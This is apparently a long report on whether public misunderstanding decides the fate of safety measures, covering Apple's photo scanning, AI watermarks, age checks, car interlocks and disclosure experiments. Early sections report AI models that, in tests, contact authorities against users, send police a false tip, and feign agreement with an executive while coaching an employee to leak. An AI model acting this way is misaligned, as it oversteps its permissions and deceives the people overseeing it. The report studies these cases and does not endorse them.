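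On 22 May, the day the model launched, Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, posted on X that if Claude thought "you're doing something egregiously immoral", it would use command-line tools to contact the press or regulators, or try to lock you out. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities, press* reproduces the post. Bowman mentioned the serious wrongdoing and the tools, but not the special instructions or that this had happened in tests. He also wrote "you", which put every reader in the place of the fraudulent drug company.

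Others shortened it further. Ground News' *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus feature that contacts authorities, press* preserves VentureBeat's first headline, which called the behavior a "feature" and reduced "egregiously immoral" to "immoral". VentureBeat later corrected "feature" because Anthropic had not designed the model to do this, but it kept its nickname for the behavior, "ratting" mode. A co-founder of Raindrop AI, a company that monitors AI products, wrote that Claude would call the police on someone doing "something illegal", a phrase that could include downloading a pirated film.

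Wccftech's headline, *Anthropic faces backlash as Claude 4 Opus can autonomously alert authorities*, also left out the tests. Fast Feed's *Why Anthropic’s New AI Model Sometimes Tries to ‘Snitch’*, a short summary of another outlet's article, claimed that Anthropic boasted of the model's conscience, but noted that the company hadn't designed the behavior into the product.

The story could be shortened without misleading people. Willison wrote that Claude would snitch on people who told it to "take initiative" and then behaved atrociously. This was as brief as any of the headlines, but readers could tell that an ordinary chat was safe.

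Bowman's post originally left out much of the context. He soon edited it to mention the prompting and the tools, then deleted it, saying that people were pulling it out of context.

| Version | Serious wrongdoing | Access to tools | Special instructions | Seen in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bowman's first post | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| VentureBeat's first headline | No | No | No | No |
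| The Raindrop co-founder's post | No | No | No | No |
| Willison's summary | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bowman's revised posts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bowman's clarification that the behavior was "not possible in normal usage" was a fair answer to people who only chatted with Claude, but it did not cover developers, who can write their own standing instructions and give the model an email account. Bowman called the necessary prompting unusual but "not super exotic". The system card also described similar but somewhat milder actions under subtler instructions. It advised users to be careful with prompts that invite bold action, which would have been pointless if no customer could trigger the behavior.

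That June, Anthropic (2025) used more careful wording in a summary of the model's tests. It wrote that the behavior had appeared only in testing, when the model had special instructions and broad access to tools, and that the version it deployed was set up differently.

Some critics understood the conditions and still objected. A co-founder of Nous Research, which develops competing open models, asked why anyone would use such a tool when AI models mistake spicy mayo recipes for something dangerous. He was exaggerating, but Anthropic had acknowledged in the card that the model might act on incomplete or misleading information. An article published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, raised the concern that once models can report crimes, governments may require them to, and Anthropic couldn't address that by explaining its test.

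In *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out*, Dubach thought most of the outrage came from people who misunderstood the conditions. He also reported that when Willison gave various companies' models evidence of fraud and an email tool, nearly all would report the fraud. Customers who left Anthropic to avoid this behavior might therefore have found it in a competitor's model.

A Claude model did later contact the real police, but not to report its user. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The incident showed that a model can take unwanted actions on the real internet during a test, which is a good reason to worry about giving it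 access to the internet. Someone who remembers the 2025 headlines could easily mistake it for proof that those headlines were right.

### What a lab risks by publishing

Anthropic lost goodwill for describing behavior that other companies' models shared. One developer wrote that the company's statements made him root a bit more for OpenAI. If customers punish the lab that publishes a finding and ignore those that never ran the test, each lab has a reason to test less or describe its results more vaguely.

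Sharon Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, worried that the backlash would make other companies less open. She noted that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card and that Google had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. Both happened before the Claude story, so it can't have caused them, but they show that labs could already publish less without having to withdraw a model.

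Labs also have reasons to publish. Outsiders may find the behavior anyway, and a lab that reports it first can at least describe the conditions. Alarming results can also be good publicity. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026), Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, said that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to present AI as very dangerous, because it also presents itself as the company best placed to manage the danger.

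Shenk was commenting on a later Anthropic study, whose publication suggests that the backlash did not stop the company from releasing such findings. In a simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 learned that an upcoming model appeared to have failed a safety test. The company's fictional chief executive decided to release the model anyway. Claude told him that it respected his decision, then gave the evidence to a junior employee and coached her on leaking it.

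Anthropic described the study in a 14,000-word post but didn't mention there that the executive in the fictional scenario was its own, Dario Amodei. His name appeared only in the transcripts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism put the detail in its headline, along with the words "in simulations". Anthropic may have left out the most quotable detail for editorial reasons, but a lab that had learned to fear headlines would also have left it out.

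### When companies blame misunderstanding

If a company says its critics are confused, it can explain its plan again instead of changing it. Scholars of science communication have long criticized a similar way of thinking, which they call the deficit model. It assumes that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge, and that teaching them the facts should win them over.

Brian Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, challenged it with a study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northwest England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, the government found too much radioactive caesium in lamb and banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in upland areas. It first announced a three-week ban, but officials lifted the last restrictions only in 2012. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* puts the number of affected UK farms at about 9,000, with more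 than 4 million sheep.

The official advice to farmers in Cumbria relied on a false model of how caesium behaves in upland soils, as even a skeptical review of this research, Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, accepted. The farmers' distrust could have looked like ignorance of radiation, but the experts lacked knowledge too, and explaining their advice more clearly would not have corrected it. Wynne argued that people judge scientific advice partly by how far they trust the institution behind it, and that this trust depends on their relationships and identities.

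The comparison with safety measures has limits, because Cumbrian farmers knew their land, whereas few Discord users know anything about Discord's code that the company doesn't. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, tested the rival explanations with survey data and found that knowledge clearly affected attitudes toward science, but in complex combination with other influences. Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007), in *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research*, thought the attack on the deficit model was a valid criticism of a common belief among experts but had also confused matters.

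Critics of the deficit model may also have simplified their opponents' views. Nerlich (2017) reread an influential 1985 British report on public understanding of science and found no contempt for the public in it. The term "deficit model" is convenient, and people can use it without checking whether anyone held the view it describes.

A company that says it was misunderstood may be right, or it may be making an excuse. Its claim is more credible if it can name the false belief and point to a document that already contradicted it. Bowman could do this when people said that reporting users was a feature of Claude. Federighi could do it when parents feared that Apple would flag photos of their children in the bath, but not when customers said that Apple would check iCloud photos on their phones.

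## What decides whether a measure is kept, changed or withdrawn

Whether a measure survives depends a lot on who has the power to withdraw it. A company can correct its critics' mistakes and still have to give in to them, or it can keep a measure that many users still misunderstand. Discord was able to postpone its worldwide age checks by announcing the delay in a blog post, but only Parliament could have lifted the legal duty behind its British checks.

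An organization that keeps an unpopular measure can lose customers, staff and trust, while one that drops it can face fines or lawsuits and leave people unprotected. These losses come at different times, because customers who dislike a measure complain at once, while most of the people it would have protected never find out that they needed it. Angry customers complained to Apple about its photo scan within days. Two years later, a child-safety group demanded that Apple bring the scan back, and survivors sued the year after that.

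The times in this table run from a measure's announcement or launch to the first change in its design or schedule, unless otherwise noted.

| Measure | Main misconception | Main informed objection | Who decided | Time to first change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's photo matching | It looks for nudity in anyone's photos | A government could widen the search | Apple | 29 days | Apple delayed it, then dropped it |
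| Apple's Messages warnings | Apple reads everyone's messages | Alerts could expose children to hostile parents | Apple | 29 days | Apple released it without the alerts |
| EU message scanning | Every service must scan every message | It searches people who aren't suspects | Parliament and governments | 18 months | Voluntary scanning continues, and so do the talks |
| OpenAI's text watermark | It errs as often as the old classifier | Cheats can use a rival's model | OpenAI | No launch to change | OpenAI held it back, then announced a new version in 2026 |
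| Claude's watermark | It uses hidden characters | Anthropic controls who can test for it | Anthropic, under EU law | No redesign | Anthropic kept and extended it |
| Meta's "Made with AI" label | AI made the whole picture | The wording misdescribes real photographs | Meta | About 2 months | Meta reworded it and made it less prominent |
| OpenAI's safety routing | The switch is permanent | Adults lose their choice of model | OpenAI | About a week after the protest | OpenAI kept it |
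| Fable 5's hidden safeguard | It secretly switches models | Users can't tell when answers are worse | Anthropic | 2 days | Anthropic made it visible |
| Fable 5's biology filter | None that mattered | It stops harmless questions | Anthropic | About 2 months | Anthropic narrowed it |
| Discord's age checks | Everyone must scan a face or an ID | Identity data can leak | Discord | 15 days | Discord delayed them and added options |
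| British age checks | Everyone needs an ID to go online | They threaten privacy and burden small sites | Parliament | No change | The duty remains |

### Pressures on the people who decide

When the law requires a measure, the company can't decide whether to keep it, as with Discord's checks in Britain. People still protest, but to lawmakers, who usually act more slowly than companies.

Competition matters most when a company acts alone. OpenAI's 2023 survey suggested that it would lose users if it added a watermark and its rivals didn't. A rule that binds every large provider removes most of that risk.

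Dissent from specialists is harder to dismiss as confusion. Anthropic reversed its hidden safeguard after AI researchers, including some who usually support the company, cited its own documentation against it. They were also its customers and the kind of people it hires. Reuters reported at the time that Apple employees had posted hundreds of messages about the photo plan in an internal chat channel. But specialists don't always win. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed Discord's plan, and Discord went ahead with a revised version.

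The amount of work a redesign takes helps to explain the speed of some changes. Anthropic already had a fallback with a notice, so it could extend that to one more category in two days. Discord took seven months to return with more ways to prove age. Apple's critics objected to having a scanner on the phone at all, so no adjustment to the threshold or the database could have satisfied them.

Users also have to notice a measure before they can protest. ChatGPT subscribers noticed the safety routing because they knew GPT-4o's style well, but users can't see a hash comparison on a remote server. American carmakers, by contrast, once had to install a safety measure that everyone would notice.

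### The car that wouldn't start

In the early 1970s American drivers commonly defeated seat-belt reminders by fastening the belt and tucking it behind the seat, or by tying a knot in it. The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) describes the starter interlock that was meant to stop them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, required it in new 1974 models from 15 August 1973. The car would start only if the driver was seated and the belts were latched or more than four inches out of their normal position. An alarm sounded if anyone unfastened a belt during the trip.

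The rule also allowed automatic seat belts, but the industry chose interlocks, according to the LSU Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001). In a retrospective 35 years later, The Detroit Bureau described the interlock as somewhat crude and said carmakers had only six months to introduce it, but still considered it a proven way to save lives.

Drivers hated the interlock. Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor, has said that Congress received more letters complaining about it than about the Saturday Night Massacre, President Nixon's purge of the officials investigating him. Congress banned the requirement in October 1974, about 14 months after it took effect.

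Better information probably wouldn't have saved the seat belt interlock. Some drivers had mistaken ideas about seat belts, for example that it was safer to be thrown clear of a crash, but they understood the interlock. They had tried to move the car a few feet without buckling up and found that they couldn't. They also couldn't avoid the interlock by choosing another new American car, which may be why so many wrote to Congress.

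The protest against starter interlocks also led to limits on a milder measure, the seat-belt buzzer. Before 2012, the U.S. Code barred any standard that would "require or allow" an interlock, or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. Congress has since lifted the limit on buzzers, but *49 U.S.C. § 30124* still bars regulators from requiring an interlock.

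Lawmakers dropped the device without appearing to abandon safety, because they put the ban in an act that also dealt with school buses and defective cars. In *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments*, Ford (1974) presented the act as a renewed national commitment to highway safety, the year after more than 56,000 people had died on American roads.

### The "kill switch" that no car has

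The US Congress passed a mandate for impaired-driving detection in November 2021, as Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. No car on sale complies with the mandate, so no driver has yet had a trip stopped under it. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, includes the mandate's wording.

The technology can "passively monitor the performance of a driver" and "accurately identify whether that driver may be impaired". It can also, or instead, "passively and accurately detect" whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit. Either way, it must be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". NHTSA takes "passively" to mean that the driver doesn't have to do anything, such as blow into a tube.

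Opponents call this a government kill switch. Kelley Blue Book, a guide for car buyers, quotes Representative Keith Self, who claimed on X that it would let the government "shut off your car whenever it wants". The Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2026) also said that the government could disable cars remotely. The definition gives the government no such power. Kelley Blue Book explains that the law arguably does create a kill switch, but the car itself would operate it, not anyone outside.

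Other objections describe the law correctly. Some privacy advocates fear that a shutdown system could later be controlled remotely, since modern cars already communicate with their makers' servers. The informed objection to Apple's scanner was similar. *Hageman Fights Law That Mandates Government-Controlled 'Kill Switch' In All Cars*, from Representative Harriet Hageman's office, has the misconception in its headline but also reproduces a sensible question about whether a malfunction could strand people somewhere dangerous.

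MADD (2026), the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, replies that the law does not authorize remote shutdown, tracking or the sale of driver data. That is a fair answer to Self, but less reassuring about data, because carmakers can collect it without this law's authorization. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* rejects the rumor but points out that carmakers have sold customers' driving data without their knowledge, and some drivers' insurance premiums rose as a result.

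The regulator, NHTSA, supports the objection about errors. It told Congress in February 2026 that detection near the legal limit still had an unacceptably high error rate. The agency had already named false positives as an unsolved problem in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), a request for public comment. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and it warned that even 99.9% accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes.

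That range looks too low for a country in which every car has the device. If the device wrongly stopped one sober trip in 1,000, there would be about 227 million false alarms a year. NHTSA may have been describing a period when only some cars had it, but the report doesn't explain the figure. The report also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about one trip in 1,800. If the same device caught 99.9% of those, only about 36% of its interventions would be correct. A sober person who made 1,000 trips a year would average about one false alarm, although the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people.

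But 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit. MADD cites an insurance-industry institute's estimate that the technology would eventually save more than 10,000 lives a year. A person could accept both sets of figures and still not know whether to support the mandate, because that depends on how often the device would make errors, and no one has built it yet.

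### The votes on the mandate

In November 2023 Representative Thomas Massie proposed blocking the mandate's funding for a year. He told the House that the switch would be "the judge, the jury and the executioner" of the right to travel. The Washington Times (2023) reports that his amendment failed by 201 votes to 229, with 19 Republicans against it. He tried again on 22 January 2026, after the slogan had had two more years to spread, and lost by a wider margin, 164 to 268, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026).

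Opponents then won in committee. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Transportation, Housing, and Urban Development Appropriations Act* (2026) records a 33 to 26 vote on 3 June for an amendment that would stop implementation of the mandate but keep money for research. According to MADD, the text provides only that the transportation secretary "may study" the technology. MADD called the vote a victory for "years of inaccurate claims". It may be partly right, but it fought for the law and has an interest in blaming the vote on confusion. NHTSA's discouraging report had also reached Congress between the January and June votes, so members had an accurate reason to vote for the amendment.

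*Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri* (Burlison, 2026) proposed outright repeal of the mandate in May. To become law, the amendment would need the approval of both chambers and the president's signature, not just a committee vote. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) reported on 24 October that NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule for the mandate. The original deadline passed in November 2024, and the longest extension the law allows would end on 15 November 2027. Until there is a final rule, carmakers don't have to install anything.

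The slogan may not be to blame for the delay, because NHTSA is late with most things. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that Congress ordered 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and that by 2022 the agency had finished six, all of them late. Its staff has since fallen from 790 to 554. In November 2026 it also proposed giving carmakers two more years to meet its rule on automatic emergency braking, a technology with no nickname as frightening as "kill switch". *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the agency's head, who blamed slow progress in the technology.

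### Applying the four causal questions

A misconception changed an outcome only if the belief was false and widespread, correcting it would probably have reduced opposition, and the decision-maker responded to that opposition. The answers below are judgments, and many of them are weak.

| Measure | False? | Widespread? | Would a correction have reduced opposition? | Did the decision-maker respond to it? |
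|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's photo matching | Yes | Probably | Slightly | Perhaps in the delay, but hardly in the withdrawal |
| Apple's Messages warnings | Yes | Probably | Probably | Perhaps in the delay, but not in the redesign |
| EU message scanning | Depends on the draft | Unknown | Unknown | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's text watermark | Probably | Unknown | Unknown, as some users feared accurate detection | Possibly |
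| Claude's watermark | Yes | Unknown | Probably, for some people | Only by explaining |
| Meta's label | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's safety routing | Yes | Unknown | Slightly | Only by explaining |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard | Yes, but a detail | Unknown | No | No |
| Fable 5's biology filter | No | Not applicable | No | No |
| Discord's age checks | Yes, in most countries | Probably | Partly | Partly |
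| British age checks | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Starter interlock | No | Not applicable | No | No |
| Impaired-driving mandate | Yes | Unknown, though members of Congress repeated it | Unknown | Possibly, in one committee |

Meta's label comes closest to passing all four tests, but it is an unusual case because viewers, rather than protesters, held the mistaken belief. When Meta changed the wording, it both corrected the misconception and redesigned the measure.

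Discord's case comes closest to the more familiar story, in which confused users force a company to retreat. Even there, a clearer announcement in February might have shortened the delay, but Discord would probably still have faced demands for more options.

"Unknown" appears most often under the second question because hardly anyone surveyed people's beliefs during a dispute. A company could have found out in a few days by asking 1,000 users whether they expected to need an ID.

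### Measures that survived without much notice

The tables include only measures that somebody objected to. Other measures have worked for years without comparable protest, and any theory of why measures fail has to explain them too.

Many companies match photos against known abuse images on their own servers. Apple told 9to5Mac in August 2021 that it had been checking iCloud Mail attachments since 2019, two years before the uproar over iCloud Photos. The purpose was the same, but the mail checks ran on Apple's servers and few customers had heard of them.

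Many color laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to each page. The dots can encode the printer's serial number and the time of printing, to help investigators trace counterfeit money. The Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded one manufacturer's pattern in 2005. The dots became famous in 2017, when outsiders found them on a leaked intelligence report published by a news site. According to the FBI's affidavit, investigators identified the leaker, Reality Winner, through an internal check that found six people had printed the report, and through her email contact with the news site. Many people concluded instead that the dots had exposed her.

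Some color copiers refuse to copy banknotes. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out that a copier was reacting to a pattern of five small rings on the notes. Adobe put a different banknote detector, supplied by a group of central banks, into its Photoshop image editor without telling customers. When customers discovered the detector in January 2004, they complained that the company had installed secret code at governments' request, but Adobe kept it.

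Obscurity probably protected all three measures at the beginning, when they would have been easiest to abandon. But they also survived after people found out about them, so obscurity can't be the whole explanation. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google had closed the account of a father who had photographed his young son's groin for a doctor. Google had used a classifier designed to detect new abuse images, rather than a list of known ones. The police cleared him, but Google neither restored his account nor stopped scanning.

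These measures may also have lasted for other reasons. Few people want to copy a banknote, so a copier's refusal affects few users. Printer buyers can't easily find out which models leave no dots. Governments wanted all three measures, and no company could have ended server-side matching or the dots by itself. Anthropic's hidden safeguard, which had none of these advantages, lasted two days. It weakened a product for expert customers who could switch to a rival.

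A secret measure's survival isn't evidence of public consent, because people who have never heard of it haven't accepted it, and some might object if they knew. Secrecy also leaves room for new mistakes when the measure becomes public, as the story about Reality Winner shows.

### What a collection of protests hides

Studying only measures that met protest can make a factor that has no effect look important, or the reverse. Suppose that half of 400 measures have a serious design flaw and half are widely misunderstood, and that the two problems are unrelated, so 100 measures have both and 100 have neither. Every measure with at least one problem meets protest. Companies withdraw half of the flawed measures and none of the others, so misunderstanding has no effect on withdrawal. Yet among the 300 protested measures, companies withdraw 25% of the misunderstood ones and 50% of the rest, which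 makes misunderstanding appear to protect a measure.

| Group | Misunderstood measures withdrawn | Other measures withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 measures | 50 of 200 (25%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| The 300 that met protest | 50 of 200 (25%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Someone who looked only at measures that drew protests would conclude that misunderstanding protects a measure, because a measure nobody misunderstands draws protests only if it has a serious flaw. If misunderstanding gets measures withdrawn mainly by starting protests, comparing these measures with each other will also miss that effect, because all of them have already drawn protests.

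The quiet examples don't fully correct this, because they also became known, through curious researchers, leaks or news reports. The best-hidden measures and those that companies abandoned before announcing them are still missing. OpenAI's first text watermark would be among the missing abandoned ones if nobody had told a newspaper about it.

Thirteen cases are enough to disprove sweeping claims. Public understanding doesn't always decide whether a measure survives, since Claude's watermark and Britain's age checks lasted despite being misunderstood and the interlock was understood but didn't last. But the cases are not enough to estimate how much misunderstanding matters on average. The five pressures described earlier (legal duty, competition, dissent, the cost of redesign and how noticeable a measure is) can combine in 32 ways even if each is rated only as strong or weak, so most combinations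 have no case. The cases also aren't independent. Discord's users remembered an earlier breach, and the AI companies that mark text are responding to the same European law.

Comparisons within one company, such as between Apple's two features or Discord's age checks in different countries, are more informative because fewer other factors vary. Even these pairs differ in more than one way, since British users had already had age checks for months when Discord announced its worldwide plan.

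In a fairer study, researchers could use release notes to list every safety measure that a group of companies introduced in a given year, including those nobody complained about. They could then ask users what they believed about each measure and track whether it was kept, changed or withdrawn.

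## Whether clearer disclosure changes beliefs and behaviour

When users misunderstand a safety measure, the operator usually tries to explain it better. Discord did this between February and September 2026, but it also added new ways to prove age, so it's impossible to tell from the reaction in September how much the explanation achieved. Researchers can measure this in an experiment by changing only the wording.

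An explanation can affect whether people understand a measure, whether they trust it, whether they say they would use it, and what they do. Someone might understand that Apple's photo scan would cover only pictures being uploaded to iCloud, yet not trust Apple to keep that limit. Someone else might say in a survey that they would keep using iCloud, then turn it off. Researchers often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another.

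Most of the experiments below are about privacy features, grades or AI-assisted work, so they are indirect evidence about filters, scans and age checks.

### Explaining private browsing

All major web browsers have a private mode, which deletes browsing history and cookies (small files that websites use to recognize a visitor) from the user's device after each session. It does little to hide the user from websites, employers or internet providers. Many people think it does much more, and it is probably popular partly because of that mistake. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once recommended it to people who didn't want the authorities to track them.

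Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Your Secrets Are Safe*, tested the explanations that browsers display when someone opens a private window. They recruited 460 Americans online and showed each person one of 13 explanations, which they attributed to an invented browser called Onyx. Twelve came from real browsers, and the other was a deliberately vague control that said only that Onyx's engineers had carefully designed its private mode to protect privacy. Participants then predicted what would happen in 20 situations, and the researchers scored the 14 in which the right answer was the same for every browser.

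People who read the vague text got 10.4 of the 14 right on average, compared with 11.1 for Chrome's text and 11.3 for an older Chrome text. Only these two texts did significantly better than the vague one. With twelve texts compared against the control, one or two could pass the usual 5% test by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation here because both texts came from Chrome and gave the same warnings that websites, employers and internet providers might still see what readers did.

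Total scores differed only slightly, but some beliefs differed widely. The table shows how many readers wrongly thought private mode would stop someone from tracking their browsing.

| Text | Internet provider can't track | Employer can't track |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, desktop | 5.9% | 17.1% |
| Firefox, mobile | 37.1% | 45.7% |
| Brave, desktop | 5.4% | 13.5% |
| Brave, mobile | 33.3% | 50.0% |

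Both desktop texts warned about providers and employers, but neither mobile text did. Firefox's mobile text also advertised "tracking protection" without explaining that this meant blocking advertisers' trackers. Among people who read the vague control text, 40.5% were wrong about employers, so one plain sentence in Brave's desktop text seems to have corrected about two-thirds of such mistakes.

A sentence that prevents one mistake can encourage another. Firefox's desktop text about private browsing correctly said that downloads would be saved. Among people who read it, 77% wrongly thought the browser would also keep its list of recent downloads, compared with 32% of those who read the vague text. Firefox keeps only the downloaded files.

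Participants mostly kept beliefs that the texts didn't address. Across all 13 groups, 56% thought Google wouldn't save searches made in private mode while logged in to a Google account, and 27% thought private mode would protect them better from viruses. One participant had tested her belief by searching for something in private mode. When Google didn't suggest it later, she concluded that Google hadn't saved it. Wu and colleagues point out that Google had probably recorded the search anyway.

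These readers were also unusually attentive, because the researchers paid them, told them to read the text, and let them reopen it while they answered. *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode* (2018) reached a similar conclusion through interviews and design sessions with users. It found that none of the three browsers' explanations it studied conveyed the main security goal of private browsing.

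Chrome's text warned that websites, employers and internet providers might see users' activity, but it did not mention Google. In 2020 users sued Google for collecting data about what they did in private mode. Google settled in 2024. It kept private mode but agreed to delete billions of records and explain the mode more clearly.

### Explaining differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics about a group while revealing very little about any one member. Software adds random noise to the figures, so a company might report that 412 employees dislike the canteen when the true number is 409. Readers learn that the canteen is unpopular but can't work out whether a particular employee dislikes it.

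A number called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. In the basic version, adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most *e*^ε times as likely. At ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1.1 times, so one person's data hardly affects the result. At ε = 4, the limit is about 55 times. A smaller ε means better privacy but less accurate statistics.

The protection also depends on where the software adds the noise. In local differential privacy, the user's device adds it before sending anything, so the organization never has the true answer. In central differential privacy, the organization collects true answers and adds noise only to what it publishes. A hacker who breaks into the organization's database would find noisy answers in a local system and real ones in a central system. Both systems are called differential privacy, and most public descriptions don't mention the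 difference.

*I need a better description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) reports two surveys of 2,424 Americans in total. Participants imagined that a friend had asked for their salary on behalf of a pay-transparency group, or that their doctor had asked to share their medical records with a research charity.

In the first survey, 1,216 people chose which kinds of leak they would want to know about before deciding. The most common choice, at 60%, was whether another organization could get their data. Only 41% chose whether published charts could expose them, the one leak on the list that both local and central systems are built to prevent.

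The researchers then told participants the likelihood of each leak they had chosen. Among those worried about hackers, hearing that there was no risk roughly tripled the odds of sharing, compared with hearing that the risk was higher than that of a bank account breach. This would raise a 50% chance of sharing to about 75%. Hearing that the risk was low didn't reassure people worried about the police getting their data with a court order, but hearing that there was no risk doubled their odds of sharing. This suggests that a lower risk is enough to reassure people about some leaks, but that for others they need to hear there is no risk.

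In the second survey, 1,208 people saw either no description of differential privacy or one of six based on 76 real examples from companies, journalists and academics. Every description raised people's expectations of privacy in some respect. One that promised "almost no risk" had the strongest effect. It made the odds of believing that hackers couldn't get the data 2.6 times as high, and the odds of believing that the police couldn't 1.9 times as high. Both beliefs are right for a typical local system but wrong for a typical central one, so a company running a central system could mislead people with a sentence that many experts would accept.

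None of the six descriptions made people significantly more willing to share. The odds ratios ranged from 0.94 to 1.48, but each group had only about 170 people, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. For the most persuasive description, the data were compatible with anything from a slight decrease in the odds to more than a doubling. Participants' expectations changed much more clearly than their willingness to share.

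Cummings and colleagues think this is because the descriptions often didn't address the reader's concerns. A person who fears that the charity will pass on their records gains little from a sentence about statistical noise in charts. The brief texts in the German scanning experiment, which barely changed approval, may also have failed to address what worried their readers.

The earlier paper *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020) found that promising differential privacy did make people more willing to share sensitive data. Xiong and colleagues tested whether participants had understood the description, showed it again to those who hadn't, and excluded those who failed a second time. A company can't exclude customers who misread its announcement. The two results are compatible if explanations persuade people who understand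 them but most people don't understand them.

### Giving people the odds

In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) tried to explain ε itself. They asked 963 Americans to imagine a workplace survey about whether their manager supported them. In the scenario, the participant wanted to answer "no" but feared retaliation from the manager, who knew that everyone else on the team would answer "yes".

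The true number of "no" answers was therefore 0 or 1, depending on the participant. The company would add noise and send the manager the result. A manager who understood the method would suspect the participant if the reported number was above 0.5. When the true number is 0, noise pushes the report above 0.5 with probability

½*e*^(−ε/2).

At ε = 0.5 this is about 39%. Because the noise is symmetrical, a true count of 1 stays above 0.5 in about 61% of cases. The researchers could then tell participants that 39 of 100 possible reports would make the manager suspect them if they kept quiet, and 61 of 100 if they complained.

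| ε | Reports out of 100 that raise suspicion if you keep quiet | If you complain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

Some participants read these odds as text, and others also saw them as rows of colored icons. A third group instead got examples of the numbers that the manager might receive, some of which were negative or fractional. One comparison group got a scenario with no privacy protection, and another got a description adapted from Xiong and colleagues that left out ε.

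People who saw the odds, with or without icons, understood the risk better than those who saw the examples. They were also more likely than people who read the description without ε to feel that they had enough information to decide. The examples apparently confused people, who felt less informed than those in the scenario with no privacy protection. Concrete examples are a standard recommendation for explaining technology, but they may not help when they are hard to interpret, as with a negative number of employees.

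None of the formats made people meaningfully more confident that they understood the protection, even when their answers improved. A company that only asks users whether its explanation was clear could therefore miss an improvement in understanding. It could also choose a worse explanation, since people in the chatbot experiment rated the vaguest kind of refusal as the most transparent.

Participants who learned about ε were much more willing to answer honestly than those whose description omitted it, and their willingness fell as the protection got weaker. This is how informed consent should work. It also means the same honest disclosure will increase support for a strong safeguard and reduce it for a weak one.

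The odds format also suits measures with a known error rate, such as facial age estimation, fairly well. It is less useful for a danger whose odds nobody can calculate, such as a future government demanding that Apple widen its search.

Specialists want different information from ordinary users. *We Need a Standard* (2025) reports that experts in differential privacy agreed a standard label should contain technical quantities including ε and δ, which limits the probability that the guarantee fails. One called ε "a Rosetta Stone" for comparing systems. An expert can use a label that reads "ε = 4" to check a company's claims, but most employees would need the 7 and the 93.

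### How much explanation people trust

People can trust a system more after an explanation without understanding it any better. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 people who had submitted an essay in a free online course. Other learners graded each essay, and software adjusted the grade to correct for harsh, generous or careless graders. Learners had also graded their own essays, so Kizilcec knew who had expected a higher grade than they received.

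He randomly varied what they saw with their result. One group saw only the final grade, a second also read a short explanation of how the adjustment made up for biased graders, and a third got the explanation along with the original grades and the adjustments. Everyone then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. The table gives the average of these ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

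| What learners saw | Grade well below expectations | Other grades |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

With no explanation, disappointed learners trusted the system much less than the others. The short explanation removed this difference, but adding the extra figures brought it back. Kizilcec suggests that the figures may have confused people or drawn their attention back to the disappointing result.

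This study is a common source for the advice to explain a system in moderate detail, but it only weakly supports a general rule. Its 103 participants were split among six groups, and the paper doesn't directly test whether disappointed learners trusted the short explanation more than the long one. The gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied learners also narrowed partly because satisfied learners' trust was about half a point lower with the explanation than without it, although that difference could be due to chance. The short explanation also described the adjustment as a correction for bias, so it gave people a reason to consider the system fair as well as a description of it.

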